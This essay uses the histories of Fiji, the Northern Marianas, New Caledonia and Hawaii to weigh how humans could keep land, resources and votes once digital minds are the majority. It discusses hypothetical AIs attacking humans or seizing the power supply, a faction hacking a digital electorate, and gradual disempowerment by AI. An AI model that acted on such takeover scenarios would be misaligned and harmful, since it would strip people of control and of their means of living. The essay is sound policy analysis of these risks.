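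A new constitution in 1997 opened the office of prime minister to everyone, and in 1999 Mahendra Chaudhry became the first Indo-Fijian to hold it. On 19 May 2000, armed men led by the businessman George Speight stormed parliament, claiming to act for indigenous Fijians, and held Chaudhry hostage for 56 days. The army later arrested Speight, but Chaudhry did not return to office.

The reserved seats ended after another coup in 2006, when the head of the army, Frank Bainimarama, himself an indigenous Fijian, overthrew a government he accused of corruption and of favouring Fijians. His government's 2013 constitution put all citizens on a single electoral roll and abolished ethnic seats. It gave the chiefs no veto but kept the ban on permanently transferring Fijian land.

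The philosopher Joseph Carens had already made a similar distinction in *Democracy and Respect for Difference* (1992), an article on Fiji. He defended the land system and some of the chiefs' traditional role, but not the 1987 coup. Fijian culture depends heavily on land that groups hold in common, and individual sales could destroy that culture even if most Fijians wanted to preserve it. Carens thought Fijians could protect their way of life without denying their fellow citizens an equal share in government.

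The land system also harmed Indo-Fijian cane farmers. Most rented their fields, and when their 30-year leases began to expire in 1997, thousands of families had to leave, including some who had farmed the same land for generations. By Stilz's argument about lives built in a place, they had a claim to stay even though they could never own the land. A ban on sales is therefore easier to defend if it comes with long, renewable leases.

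### The Northern Mariana Islands: a land rule and a vote about it

The Northern Mariana Islands lie north of Guam in the western Pacific. The United States administered them for the United Nations after the Second World War, and in the 1970s the islanders negotiated an agreement for closer union with it, called the Covenant. According to the District Court for the Northern Mariana Islands (2014), the local legislature approved the Covenant, voters approved it in a plebiscite, and Congress ratified it in March 1976.

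Section 805 of the Covenant requires the islands' government to restrict the acquisition of land to people of Northern Marianas descent. The section, as quoted in *Davis v. Commonwealth Election Commission et al*, is meant "to protect them against exploitation" and to promote their economic advancement and self-sufficiency. The restriction was compulsory only until 25 years after the United States ended its trusteeship in 1986. The islanders have been free to drop it since 2011, but they have kept it.

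Article XII of the islands' constitution puts the restriction into practice. *Davis v. Commonwealth Election Comm'n* explains that people who are not of Northern Marianas descent can lease land for at most 55 years. The limit also applies to a local company unless all its directors are of Northern Marianas descent and people of that descent own all its voting shares. Without this rule, a foreign investor could buy land by setting up a company with a local partner.

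The islands' government, not Washington, controlled immigration until 2009. To promote economic growth, it let garment factories and hotels bring in workers, mostly from the Philippines and China, much as a human government might permit the mass production of digital workers. The population rose from about 17,000 in 1980 to 69,000 in 2000. But most of the workers were not US citizens and couldn't vote, so the islanders lost their majority in the population well before they risked losing it among voters.

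The main test of the land rule began when Concepcion Wabol sued to cancel a lease she had granted. It ran for 30 years with an option for 20 more, and she had granted it when the limit was still 40 years in total. In *Wabol v. Muna*, the Commonwealth Trial Court voided the part beyond 40 years. The leaseholders argued that the limit discriminated by race, and the case reached a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, as *Wabol v. Villacrusis*.

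Judge Poole had to decide whether the constitutional guarantee of equal protection restricted what the United States and the islands could do about land. He upheld the limit. He relied on the Insular Cases, Supreme Court decisions from the early twentieth century. As *Third Class Citizens* explains, under these decisions the Constitution applies only "in part" in territories such as the Northern Marianas. Poole reasoned that a constitutional right did not extend to the islands if applying it there would be impractical and anomalous. He thought it would be anomalous to use equal protection to make the United States break its promise to protect the islanders' land and culture.

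This is an uncomfortable basis for an indigenous right, because the Insular Cases rested partly on the belief that the people of the new colonies were too alien to share in American government. American Samoa has a similar land rule, which its High Court upheld in *Craddick v. Territorial Registrar* in 1980. In *Colony in the Crosshairs*, Harootunian calls the reasoning in the two cases completely incompatible. The Samoan court accepted that equal protection applied but decided that preserving Samoan land and culture was important enough to justify the rule. Harootunian compares both decisions with the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard, which largely ended the use of race in university admissions. Poole's approach may not last, and if the Supreme Court ever rejected it, the Marianas rule would have to satisfy the much stricter standard in the Harvard case.

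The Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. Commonwealth Election Comm'n* (2016) describes a 1999 amendment that redefined "voters" so that only people of Northern Marianas descent could vote on proposals to change Article XII, the land rule that benefited them. John Davis, a US citizen who lived in the islands but lacked the required ancestry, sued for a vote.

He won. The Saipan Tribune's *9th Circuit Affirms Manglona’s Ruling* reports that the appeals court agreed with the trial judge, Ramona Manglona, that the restriction was based on race and violated the Fifteenth Amendment. That amendment bars states from denying a citizen the vote because of race. Manglona had also found that the restriction was not narrowly tailored to its purpose.

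The same court had therefore upheld a descent-based limit on land but struck down one on voting. The rulings differed partly because of what the United States had agreed to. Under the Covenant, federal law applies without prejudice to section 805, so the land rule had an exemption that both sides had negotiated. The voting rule, which the islanders had added on their own more than 20 years later, had no such exemption, and the Covenant expressly applies the Fifteenth Amendment to the islands.

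American courts have consistently struck down such voting rules. In *Davis v. Guam* (2019), Judge Berzon's court struck down a rule that limited a planned vote on Guam's future to "Native Inhabitants" and their descendants, although the vote would only have been advisory. Berzon cited both the Hawaiian and the Marianas cases.

The land rule survived the opening of the vote. In November 2014, a few months after Manglona's decision, voters in the islands approved an amendment to Article XII that replaced the requirement of one-quarter Chamorro or Carolinian ancestry with "at least some degree", so the rule now protects more people. But this was a mild test, because the amendment did not open land sales to everyone and most of the foreign workers still had no vote.

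### New Caledonia: a vote for long-term residents

France annexed New Caledonia, an archipelago east of Australia, in 1853 and moved many of its indigenous people, the Kanak, onto reserves. In 1972, when the Kanak were already a minority, the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote that mass immigration by French citizens would help to contain Kanak nationalism.

After deadly violence in the 1980s, France and the territory's leaders agreed in 1988 to hold a vote on independence ten years later. According to a document on the website of France's lower house, the Assemblée nationale, only people already registered to vote in 1988 were to take part, so that every voter would have lived there at least ten years. As 1998 approached, the two sides decided that a final vote was too risky and negotiated the Nouméa Accord instead. It kept the restricted electorate, gave the territory more self-government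 and promised later referendums.

Unlike the rules in Hawaii and the Marianas, which depended on ancestry, this one depended mainly on residence. A European family that had lived in Nouméa since the 1970s could vote. But the Accord did not say clearly whether people who arrived after 1998 could vote after living there for ten years. Canayer (2026) recounts in *Proposition de loi organique portant intégration des natifs dans le corps électoral*, a report to the French Senate, that France's Constitutional Council decided in 1999 that they could. The Council reasoned that if the Accord could be read in two ways, the right reading was the one closer to ordinary constitutional principles, which include equal suffrage. In 2007, parliament overrode the Council by amending the constitution. Almost everyone who arrived after November 1998 has since been barred, however long they stay, from voting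 in provincial elections, which also decide the territory's congress.

Two international bodies had accepted the restrictions before the freeze. In *Gillot v. France* (2002), the UN Human Rights Committee rejected a complaint by 21 French citizens about the referendums. It found it reasonable to limit a vote on self-determination to people with strong enough ties to the territory. In *Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar complaint about voting for the congress, brought by a university lecturer who had arrived in 1995. A ten-year wait would normally be hard to justify, but the court thought New Caledonia's violent history and transition to a new status justified one there. Neither body was considering a permanent exclusion, so their approval does not obviously extend to the frozen roll. However, France's Cour de cassation (2025) notes that the Constitutional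 Council has since upheld part of the rule on the provincial electorate.

The provincial roll excluded 7.5 per cent of the territory's registered voters in 1999 and 19.3 per cent in 2023, according to *Proposition de loi organique portant régularisation des natifs dans le corps électoral* (Gosselin, 2026), a report to the lower house. Some of this increase came from a 2018 drive to register people automatically, which revealed excluded voters whom earlier figures had missed. By April 2026 the share had fallen to 17.1 per cent, or 37,492 people, partly because many residents left after the unrest of 2024.

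More than 10,500 of those people had been born in New Caledonia. Of these, 4,145 had customary civil status, under which Kanak custom governs family matters, inheritance and customary land. So a rule meant largely to protect Kanak influence had denied thousands of Kanak a vote. A rule that gave the vote only to humans whose families had lived in a country before the first digital minds could have similar results, such as excluding a child whose parents had arrived a year too late.

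The restriction did not give the Kanak control. In *New Caledonia's Election to Set the Stage for New Talks With France*, Wilson (2026) reports that 57 per cent of voters rejected independence in 2018 and 53 per cent in 2020. Most Kanak boycotted the third referendum in 2021, in which 96.5 per cent of those who voted rejected independence. However, supporters of independence went from 18 seats in the territory's 54-seat congress in 2004 to 25 in 2014, while loyalists fell from 36 to 29.

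In 2024, the French government tried to open New Caledonia's provincial electoral roll to everyone born in the territory and to citizens who had lived there for ten continuous years. Riots broke out in May as the National Assembly passed the bill. At least 14 people died, and the government abandoned the reform. New Caledonia's pro-independence deputy Emmanuel Tjibaou later told an Assembly committee that France could have avoided the violence by talking first, and that an agreement on a wider electorate was still possible.

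On 12 July 2025, France and the territory's main parties signed an agreement at Bougival, near Paris. It would have created a State of New Caledonia within France, with its own nationality. Most French citizens who had lived there for ten years could eventually have obtained this nationality and, with it, the provincial vote. Under a bill in the Sénat, France's upper house, New Caledonians would have voted on the agreement under the restricted rules for self-determination votes, so newcomers would have had no say in whether to admit them. But the main independence coalition, the FLNKS, withdrew its signature in August after consulting its members, according to *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), an article in the Basque nationalist weekly Enbata. On 2 April 2026, the lower house rejected the bill to carry out the agreement.

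Parliament then made a smaller change, adding the excluded people born in New Caledonia to the roll. The FLNKS group in the territory's congress opposed even this, because it wanted any change to be part of a full political settlement. The Constitutional Council approved the law on 28 May, according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). One month later, the territory held its first provincial elections since 2019, with 192,584 people on the roll, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026). That left about 12 per cent of registered voters excluded. In the Southern Province, where about three-quarters of the population live, loyalists won 28 of the 40 seats.

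By late 2026, there was still no settlement. One independence party, the UPM, considered the Bougival agreement dead but hoped to keep its proposals for a New Caledonian state and nationality (Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027*, 2026). On 25 November, France's overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, said she would respect the local parties' decision not to resume talks before the presidential term ends in 2027. She added that this would not mean keeping the status quo, and mentioned changes to the law on the territory's institutions (Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, *Avenir institutionnel*, 2026).

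### Why land rules lasted longer

Land rules have generally lasted longer than special voting rules. Fiji kept its ban on land sales through four coups and several constitutions but abolished its reserved seats. American courts let the Marianas limit land ownership by descent but would not let the Marianas, Guam or Hawaii limit voting in the same way. New Caledonia's restricted electoral roll is the exception, and it has survived only with amendments and through deadly unrest.

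One reason is that a land rule takes less from other people than a voting rule does. A Filipino hotel owner on Saipan can lease a site for 55 years, and if she becomes a citizen, she can vote to change the rule. Someone without a vote has no peaceful way to change any rule, including the one that excludes them. This also explains why a residence rule is more acceptable than one based on ancestry, since a newcomer can wait ten years but can't change who their ancestors were. When France froze the roll in 2007, many newcomers could no longer qualify by waiting, and most of the rule's legal and political difficulties date from then.

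But the evidence for land rules is weaker than it looks, because neither Fiji's rule nor the Marianas' has long faced a majority that wanted to repeal it and had the votes to do so. Indigenous Fijians became the majority again, and most of the workers who outnumbered the islanders in the Marianas couldn't vote.

The Hawaiian homesteads come closest to such a test. Native Hawaiians are now about a fifth of the state's population, yet the homesteads have lasted for more than a century, partly because Congress made keeping them a condition of statehood in 1959. But many Hawaiians died while waiting for a lease, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $328 million to settle a lawsuit over the delays. Humans who kept a legal right to land under a digital majority could face similar delays if the officials in charge of it had little reason to hurry.

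### Who enforced the rules

The Hawaiian kingdom had to enforce its own rules, and it could no longer do so once others had more money and guns. Its treaties with foreign powers were meant to protect it from other states, not from a conspiracy of its own residents. When an American diplomat supported that conspiracy, no other power intervened.

Indigenous Fijians were better able to defend themselves after Britain left, because they made up nearly all of the army. But nobody could stop the army from going further than protection required. In 1987, it removed a government that Fijians and Indo-Fijians had both helped to elect, in order to defend land that was not in danger. Humans who kept control of the weapons after losing their majority would also be tempted to go too far, and the digital minds might not be able to emigrate as many Indo-Fijians did.

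In the Marianas and New Caledonia, enforcement depended on a larger state with interests of its own. The United States, which had earlier helped overthrow the government of Hawaii, kept its promise about land in the Marianas. France encouraged the immigration that made a restricted electorate necessary, then guaranteed the Kanak that restriction, and in 2024 tried to loosen it without their agreement. The courts did not stop the attempt, and the government gave way only after riots.

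An outside guarantor therefore seems to help most when both sides negotiated the rule and breaking it would have serious consequences. A guarantor that can change the rule alone is less reliable. This conclusion is tentative, since the four cases were chosen because they resemble the human case in some way. They leave out peoples whose protections vanished so completely that few people remember them, and others who became a minority without serious conflict. Colonial powers also shaped all four places, so it is hard to separate the effects of a rule from those of American, British or French power.

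Every group in these cases was human. Hawaiians and Chinese labourers married each other, and many people in Hawaii today descend from both. Indo-Fijians who left for Australia or Canada changed Fiji's ethnic balance within a decade. Digital minds could not have children with humans, and they could multiply much faster than any of these newcomers.

Each of these peoples could also appeal to outsiders, which humanity could not do if every state had a digital majority. The Hawaiians had sympathisers in Washington, the Kanak have supporters across the Pacific, and the UN still lists New Caledonia as a territory awaiting decolonisation.

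## Keeping human protections once digital minds are the majority

Suppose humans, while they still govern, pass a law reserving enough farmland and electricity for every human. Twenty years later, digital minds cast 99 per cent of the votes, and a popular party wants the electricity for something else. An ordinary law lasts only until a majority wants to repeal it, and if every state had a digital majority, no outsider would step in to save the law.

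An agreement between humans and digital minds would be hard to enforce. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers a contract in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy or disempower each other. If one side broke the contract and won, the loser would have no working court to sue in. A digital majority might be able to break the contract without fighting, since it could appoint the judges who would hear the case.

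Human protections would also have to last through a lot of political change. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property keep happening at their usual intervals, but in digital time, a human would have to survive an implausibly large number of them. For example, a society that runs 1,000 times faster than human brains and has one upheaval per subjective century would have one about every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year human life.

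### Making a law hard to repeal

Lawmakers can try to protect a rule by entrenching it, which makes it harder to change than ordinary law. Many constitutions require a two-thirds vote for amendments, but even a nine-tenths requirement would not protect humans if they had only one per cent of the votes. A veto for the protected group would be more useful. Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal representation in the Senate without its consent, so Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has as many senators as California. A human chamber of parliament could have a similar veto over changes to human land rights. Germany's constitution goes further and forbids some amendments altogether, including any that would abandon its commitment to human dignity.

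A determined majority can still replace the whole constitution, or rely on judges who will not enforce it. In an 1867 treaty, the United States promised the Kiowa and Comanche that no further sale of their reservation would be valid unless three-quarters of their adult men signed it. In 1900 Congress opened the reservation to settlers even though too few men had signed. The Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) that Congress had the power to break the treaty. The Kiowa and Comanche had the kind of veto that humans might want, but the other side's court decided whether to enforce it.

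Entrenchment also faces the objection that the dead should not bind the living. Thomas Jefferson made this argument in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that the living inherit improvements made by the dead and owe something in return.

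Digital minds running 1,000 times faster than human brains would experience about 19 years in a week. Those who accepted a rule one Monday might all have been replaced by the next, while the humans who wrote it were still alive. Their successors could complain that a small group of very old people was binding everyone else, though not that the dead were. Madison's reply has some force here, because digital minds would inherit power stations, science and their own existence from humans. But it would more easily justify a modest obligation, such as letting humans keep their homes and food supply, than a permanent human veto over taxes.

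### Limits on copying

Humans could try to avoid becoming a small minority in the first place. Shulman and Bostrom suggest two ways to limit the mass reproduction of digital minds. Anyone who wanted to create a mind might have to post a bond large enough to meet the mind's needs, or governments might issue a fixed number of permits.

A bond would stop people from creating minds they could not support, which would protect the welfare budget. It would not limit the number of minds that could support themselves, so those minds could still outvote humans. Permits would limit numbers directly. If a million digital minds grew by 10 per cent a year and the human population stayed the same, they would outnumber humans in about 95 years. At 2 per cent a year, it would take about 456 years.

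Both methods require inspectors to know what is running on every computer powerful enough to hold a mind. Bostrom and Shulman accept this, partly because someone could otherwise imprison or abuse digital minds unseen. To protect privacy, they suggest digital inspectors that examine a machine, report any crime and forget everything else.

A single country that refused to take part could undo the scheme, because its economy and population would soon be far larger than those of other countries. Bostrom and Shulman see the same danger in outer space, where a society with access to unclaimed resources could outgrow societies without it and leave them powerless. And if a limit only delays a digital majority, that majority can repeal it once it arrives.

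### Votes for copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people might share a single vote with their copies, which would let digital minds multiply without gaining votes. If 10,000 digital citizens each made a million copies, there would be about ten billion digital minds, but together they would cast only 10,000 votes, and humans would still outvote them by a huge margin.

Unlike a limit on copying, this rule could not be repealed without human votes. But it would leave most of the world's people with almost no say. That may be fair to someone who makes a thousand copies the night before an election, but it is harder to justify to a copy who has lived apart from the original for three subjective centuries and no longer shares its views. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities, much as a person today answers for what she did last year.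 They note that two copies could be more alike than a human is to her much younger self, but the comparison weakens as the copies grow apart.

The rule would also need a register of every mind's origins and a legal definition of a copy. A company could avoid the rule by training a new mind instead of duplicating an old one, or by changing each duplicate slightly. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to minds that a company creates, since a company has no vote to share with them. Giving those minds no votes would exclude most of the digital population, while giving them one each would do little to protect humans.

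### A majority built to protect humans

Shulman and Bostrom's most ambitious idea is for humans to create a supermajority of digital minds that lead good lives and want to uphold human protections. These minds would design their successors to want the same. Humans would then not need a majority of votes to keep their protections.

This would require developers to instil a lasting motive reliably, and current methods are imperfect. Even small errors could accumulate. If 99.9 per cent of the minds in each generation passed the commitment on and nothing restored it in the rest, the committed minds would lose their majority after 693 generations, or just over 13 years at one generation a week. Exact copying would prevent this drift, but perfect copies of old minds might lose out to newer ones that devoted no resources to humans. Bostrom and Shulman expect that without regulation, evolution would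 override the values of existing voters in favour of whatever reproduces fastest in the short run.

Someone could also attack the digital majority directly. Bostrom and Shulman point out that massacring a country's humans destroys much of its production, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces its digital minds can keep using their hardware. A faction that disliked human privileges could therefore replace the electorate without damaging the economy.

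Designing minds so that they will agree to human privileges also raises a moral objection. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with raising children. Few people object when parents teach their children to respect their elders and obey the law, but many more would object if parents edited an embryo's genes to make the child obedient, because this would bypass the child's own mind. Shulman and Bostrom say they cannot fully evaluate this concern, but they see two differences in the digital case. First, parents could leave a child's natural starting point alone, while a programmer may have to choose some motives for a digital mind. Second, an engineered child might feel guilty or frustrated because the imposed desire conflicts with deeper ones, whereas designers might be able to give a digital mind a concern for humans without such a conflict.

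The first difference shows that programmers must choose a mind's motives, but it does not justify choosing the ones that suit the programmers. They could also choose motives that would serve the mind well if humans were gone. The second difference is more convincing if the motive is as light as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, leaving the mind free to pursue its own goals. A mind that is content to leave humans a small share of a very large economy gives up little. Willingly working without pay would be a much greater sacrifice, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that a single unusually compliant mind could be copied into "an enormous exploited underclass".

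They also advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially "changes that could mistakenly eliminate the will to reverse them". Designing the digital majority never to question human privileges, and to design its successors the same way, would be such a change. This advice is a reason to give digital minds a general concern for humans instead, though they could then decide that a particular privilege has become unfair, and humans could lose it.

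### Treaties enforced by AI

Humans could build a few minds to guard their protections instead of shaping every voter. Bostrom and Shulman call these "treaty bots", AIs engineered to enforce a treaty, constitution or law permanently. Exact copies could replace any that wore out, so the guardians would not change their minds or retire. Most would need at least human-level intelligence to judge, for example, whether a new power station left a nearby town with enough clean water.

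Both sides would have to trust the guardian. They could build it together and make it transparent to both, but this fails if one side cannot detect a hidden flaw the other has introduced. Or the less capable side could design it and the more capable side could inspect it. The designers would then have no reason to fear a hidden trick, but they may not be able to build a good enough guardian. Humans negotiating with far more capable minds could face both problems.

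Humans would therefore do better to build the guardians early, while they can still check the work. But an early guardian might later face much more intelligent opponents, who could find weaknesses its builders had missed. Upgrading it would mean trusting whoever wrote the upgrade. The guardian would also need enough physical power to stop a government, and with that much power it could become a ruler. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to jointly supervise any autonomous security forces, to prevent a coup.

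The objection about binding later generations applies most strongly to treaty bots. A later majority could find a way round an entrenched clause, but it could not escape a treaty bot that worked. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that the same technology could enforce minority rights or tyranny. If the framers of the US Constitution had used treaty bots to enforce it, the bots might still be returning runaway slaves to their owners.

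### How much should humans keep?

All these methods would work better if digital minds had to give up little to protect humans. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise is designed with this in mind. It leaves humans 0.01 per cent of resources, which for someone who wants to maximise total well-being is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. Both sides would gain by agreeing to it before either knew who would win a conflict.

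Whether a small share of resources would leave humans with as much as they have now depends on growth. Humans now control practically all the resources that anyone uses, so a share of one ten-thousandth would match today's total only if resources grew 10,000-fold. If the human population doubled in the meantime, resources would have to grow 20,000-fold to keep the amount per person the same.

Bostrom and Shulman later suggested three minimum levels for humans, ordered from the strongest case to the weakest, in their view. Everyone should have at least a "fantastically good life". Each person should also have at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, which comes to 0.00083 per cent in total for 8.3 billion people. Existing humanity should control a significant fraction of accessible resources and wealth, for example 10 per cent. The table shows how much total resources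 would have to grow for each share to equal what humans have now.

| Human share | Growth needed | Time at 3% growth a year | Time if resources double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 78 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.01% | 10,000-fold | 312 years | 13.3 years |
| 0.00083% | 120,000-fold | 396 years | 16.9 years |

Whether resources grow before the human share falls therefore matters as much as the final share. If the human share fell to 0.01 per cent when resources had grown only 100-fold, humans would have one per cent of what they have today, and many would starve. A sensible treaty would guarantee a fixed amount at first and switch to a percentage only when the percentage was worth more.

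Some resources, such as land, will not grow. If humans kept 0.01 per cent of the Earth's land, they would have about 14,900 square kilometres, slightly more than Northern Ireland, or 1.8 square metres each. Shulman and Bostrom's figure makes sense only if most of the wealth lies beyond Earth, and they expect the great majority of future resources to come from space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If digital minds could collect the rest, humans could keep the whole planet and still use far less than 0.01 per cent of the Sun's energy. The difficult period would come earlier, while nearly all the hardware was still on Earth.

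*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Shulman and Bostrom do not explain why such a small share could give humans 90 per cent of the benefit of having everything. Presumably they mean that extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. The post adds that Bostrom once doubted this, because future humans might find new and expensive ways to live extremely well.

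Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is demanding even on the common assumption that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount to human well-being. Moving from 100 per cent of resources to 0.01 per cent would then take humans down four steps. If having everything would put them six steps above the level at which life becomes worth living, they would keep only a third of the benefit. To keep the estimated 90 per cent, they would have to start 40 steps up, with 10^40 times as many resources as they had at that level. The estimate therefore holds only if humans are unimaginably wealthy or eventually have enough. Having enough is plausible for food and housing, but less so for someone who wants to live for a million years.

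### Legal rights for both sides

Salib and Goldstein propose protecting humans by giving AIs rights. They want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They assume only that AIs pursue their own goals and respond to incentives, not that AIs are conscious or have moral status.

They begin by modeling conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither attacked than if both did.

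Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to shut AIs down would not help much, because humans would gain by breaking it later. By the same reasoning, a digital majority's promise not to take human land would be hard to believe if the majority gained nothing by keeping it. Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Humans might trade an AI some computing time for a vaccine, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In the model, each exchange earns each side 3 points, so after 1,667 exchanges a side has earned more from peaceful trade than the 5,000 points available from an attack.

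They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But that holds only for very patient traders. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total never exceeds 3,000, however long the trade continues. For trade to be worth more than an attack, the loss in value must be less than 0.06 per cent per exchange. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that trade keeps the peace only if both sides expect it to last.

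Trade with humans also has to remain worthwhile for AIs, so humans must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, even if AIs were better at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might hire humans to maintain its servers, since humans don't need chips to live. But humans do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy were the scarce resource, the AI would do better to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Their scheme also fails against an AI so powerful that it could win a war while losing almost nothing.

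Another proposed deterrent is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. This might work against a machine without moral status, but in a society of digital minds it would threaten billions of individuals who had no part in the attack, much as nuclear deterrence threatens civilians.

Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether AIs should vote. They point out that foreign companies and non-citizens can have secure contracts without political rights, because governments would lose valuable trade by robbing them. Humans in a digital state might be in a similar position, with their property fairly safe as long as the majority gained more from trading with them than from taking their land.

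The writer Guive Assadi is more optimistic. On the podcast AXRP, he argued that AIs that own property would hesitate to seize human property, because this would make all property less secure (AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, 2026). In *The case for AI property rights*, he describes secure property as a solution to a coordination problem, one that does not require owners to like one another or be equally strong. But American history suggests that a society can take one group's property without endangering everyone else's. Settlers' titles remained secure, and became very valuable, while their government was taking land from the Kiowa and Comanche.

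Even if nobody steals anything, humans could sell their property until they had little left, and prior occupancy could not prevent that either. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author replied that this depended partly on whether humans kept an advantage in producing some goods.

### Institutions that no longer need people

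*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) raises a doubt about all these schemes. It argues that governments and markets have served people fairly well because they needed people. Workers produce most of what the economy sells, pay taxes and serve in armies, so a government that starves them ruins itself. If AI does the work, a state can live on taxes from AI profits and has less reason to care what its citizens think. Votes and consumer choices would still exist, but they would have less influence.

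In this process, each company or ministry hands decisions to AIs because its rivals are doing so. This can happen without a rebellion, and the AIs need not be conscious or have votes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans remain comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot afford land, energy or other necessities even though the economy is booming. A guarantee of 0.01 per cent would in effect allow relative disempowerment to prevent absolute disempowerment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar outcome in politics, where humans keep their votes and formal authority but no longer have the expertise or standing to challenge decisions made by AI.

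In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, so in their account society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects movements and counter-movements, and perhaps major conflict, before AI is fully in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. People delegate decisions all the time while keeping the power to change the rules, and humans would be permanently disempowered only if they had no realistic way to regain their influence.

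Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but the force of their resistance would depend partly on whether they were needed. A general strike frightens a government because it stops the trains, which it couldn't do if AI ran them. His objection is therefore a reason for humans to act early, while withholding their work still gives them leverage.

Oil states offer some evidence about how governments behave when they don't depend on taxing their people's work. Equatorial Guinea became rich from oil in the 1990s under a dictator who had held power since 1979, and most of its people remained poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it used the money to pay for pensions and public services. Good institutions can therefore survive when the state needs its citizens' taxes less. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals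 and defend its borders, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its citizens at all.

### Which protections need the word "indigenous"?

None of these proposals requires humans to be an indigenous people. A parliament can limit copying to protect its elections, and two populations can agree to divide the Sun's energy. The contracts Salib and Goldstein propose would work for any humans with something to sell.

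Ordinary human rights would cover the most urgent needs. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights already recognises a right to an adequate standard of living, regardless of who arrived first. Equality would not require paying everyone the same. The Effective Altruism Forum post compares humans with disabled people, who receive extra benefits because they need more to live on. A digital government could give humans a larger income for the same reason, although in a severe shortage, saving a human would also take more resources than saving a digital mind.

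Individual rights can guarantee a farmer food and compensation without guaranteeing that her village will survive. Indigenous rights protect communities better because they include collective ownership of land, self-government and a say over projects. But a treaty could grant the same rights to the people of a valley, or to all humans, without calling them indigenous. It could forbid land sales to outsiders and require the residents' consent to any new data centre. It could also offer digital minds a reason to keep the treaty, such as a promise not to switch them off.

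Indigenous status might matter more if humans had lost power before they negotiated anything. They would have no treaty to rely on and might have little to offer in exchange for one. Indigenous peoples have often been in that position, and their rights do not depend on having negotiated good terms. Humans could appeal to the same principle, but their success would depend on whether digital minds had kept that part of human law and thought it applied to humans.
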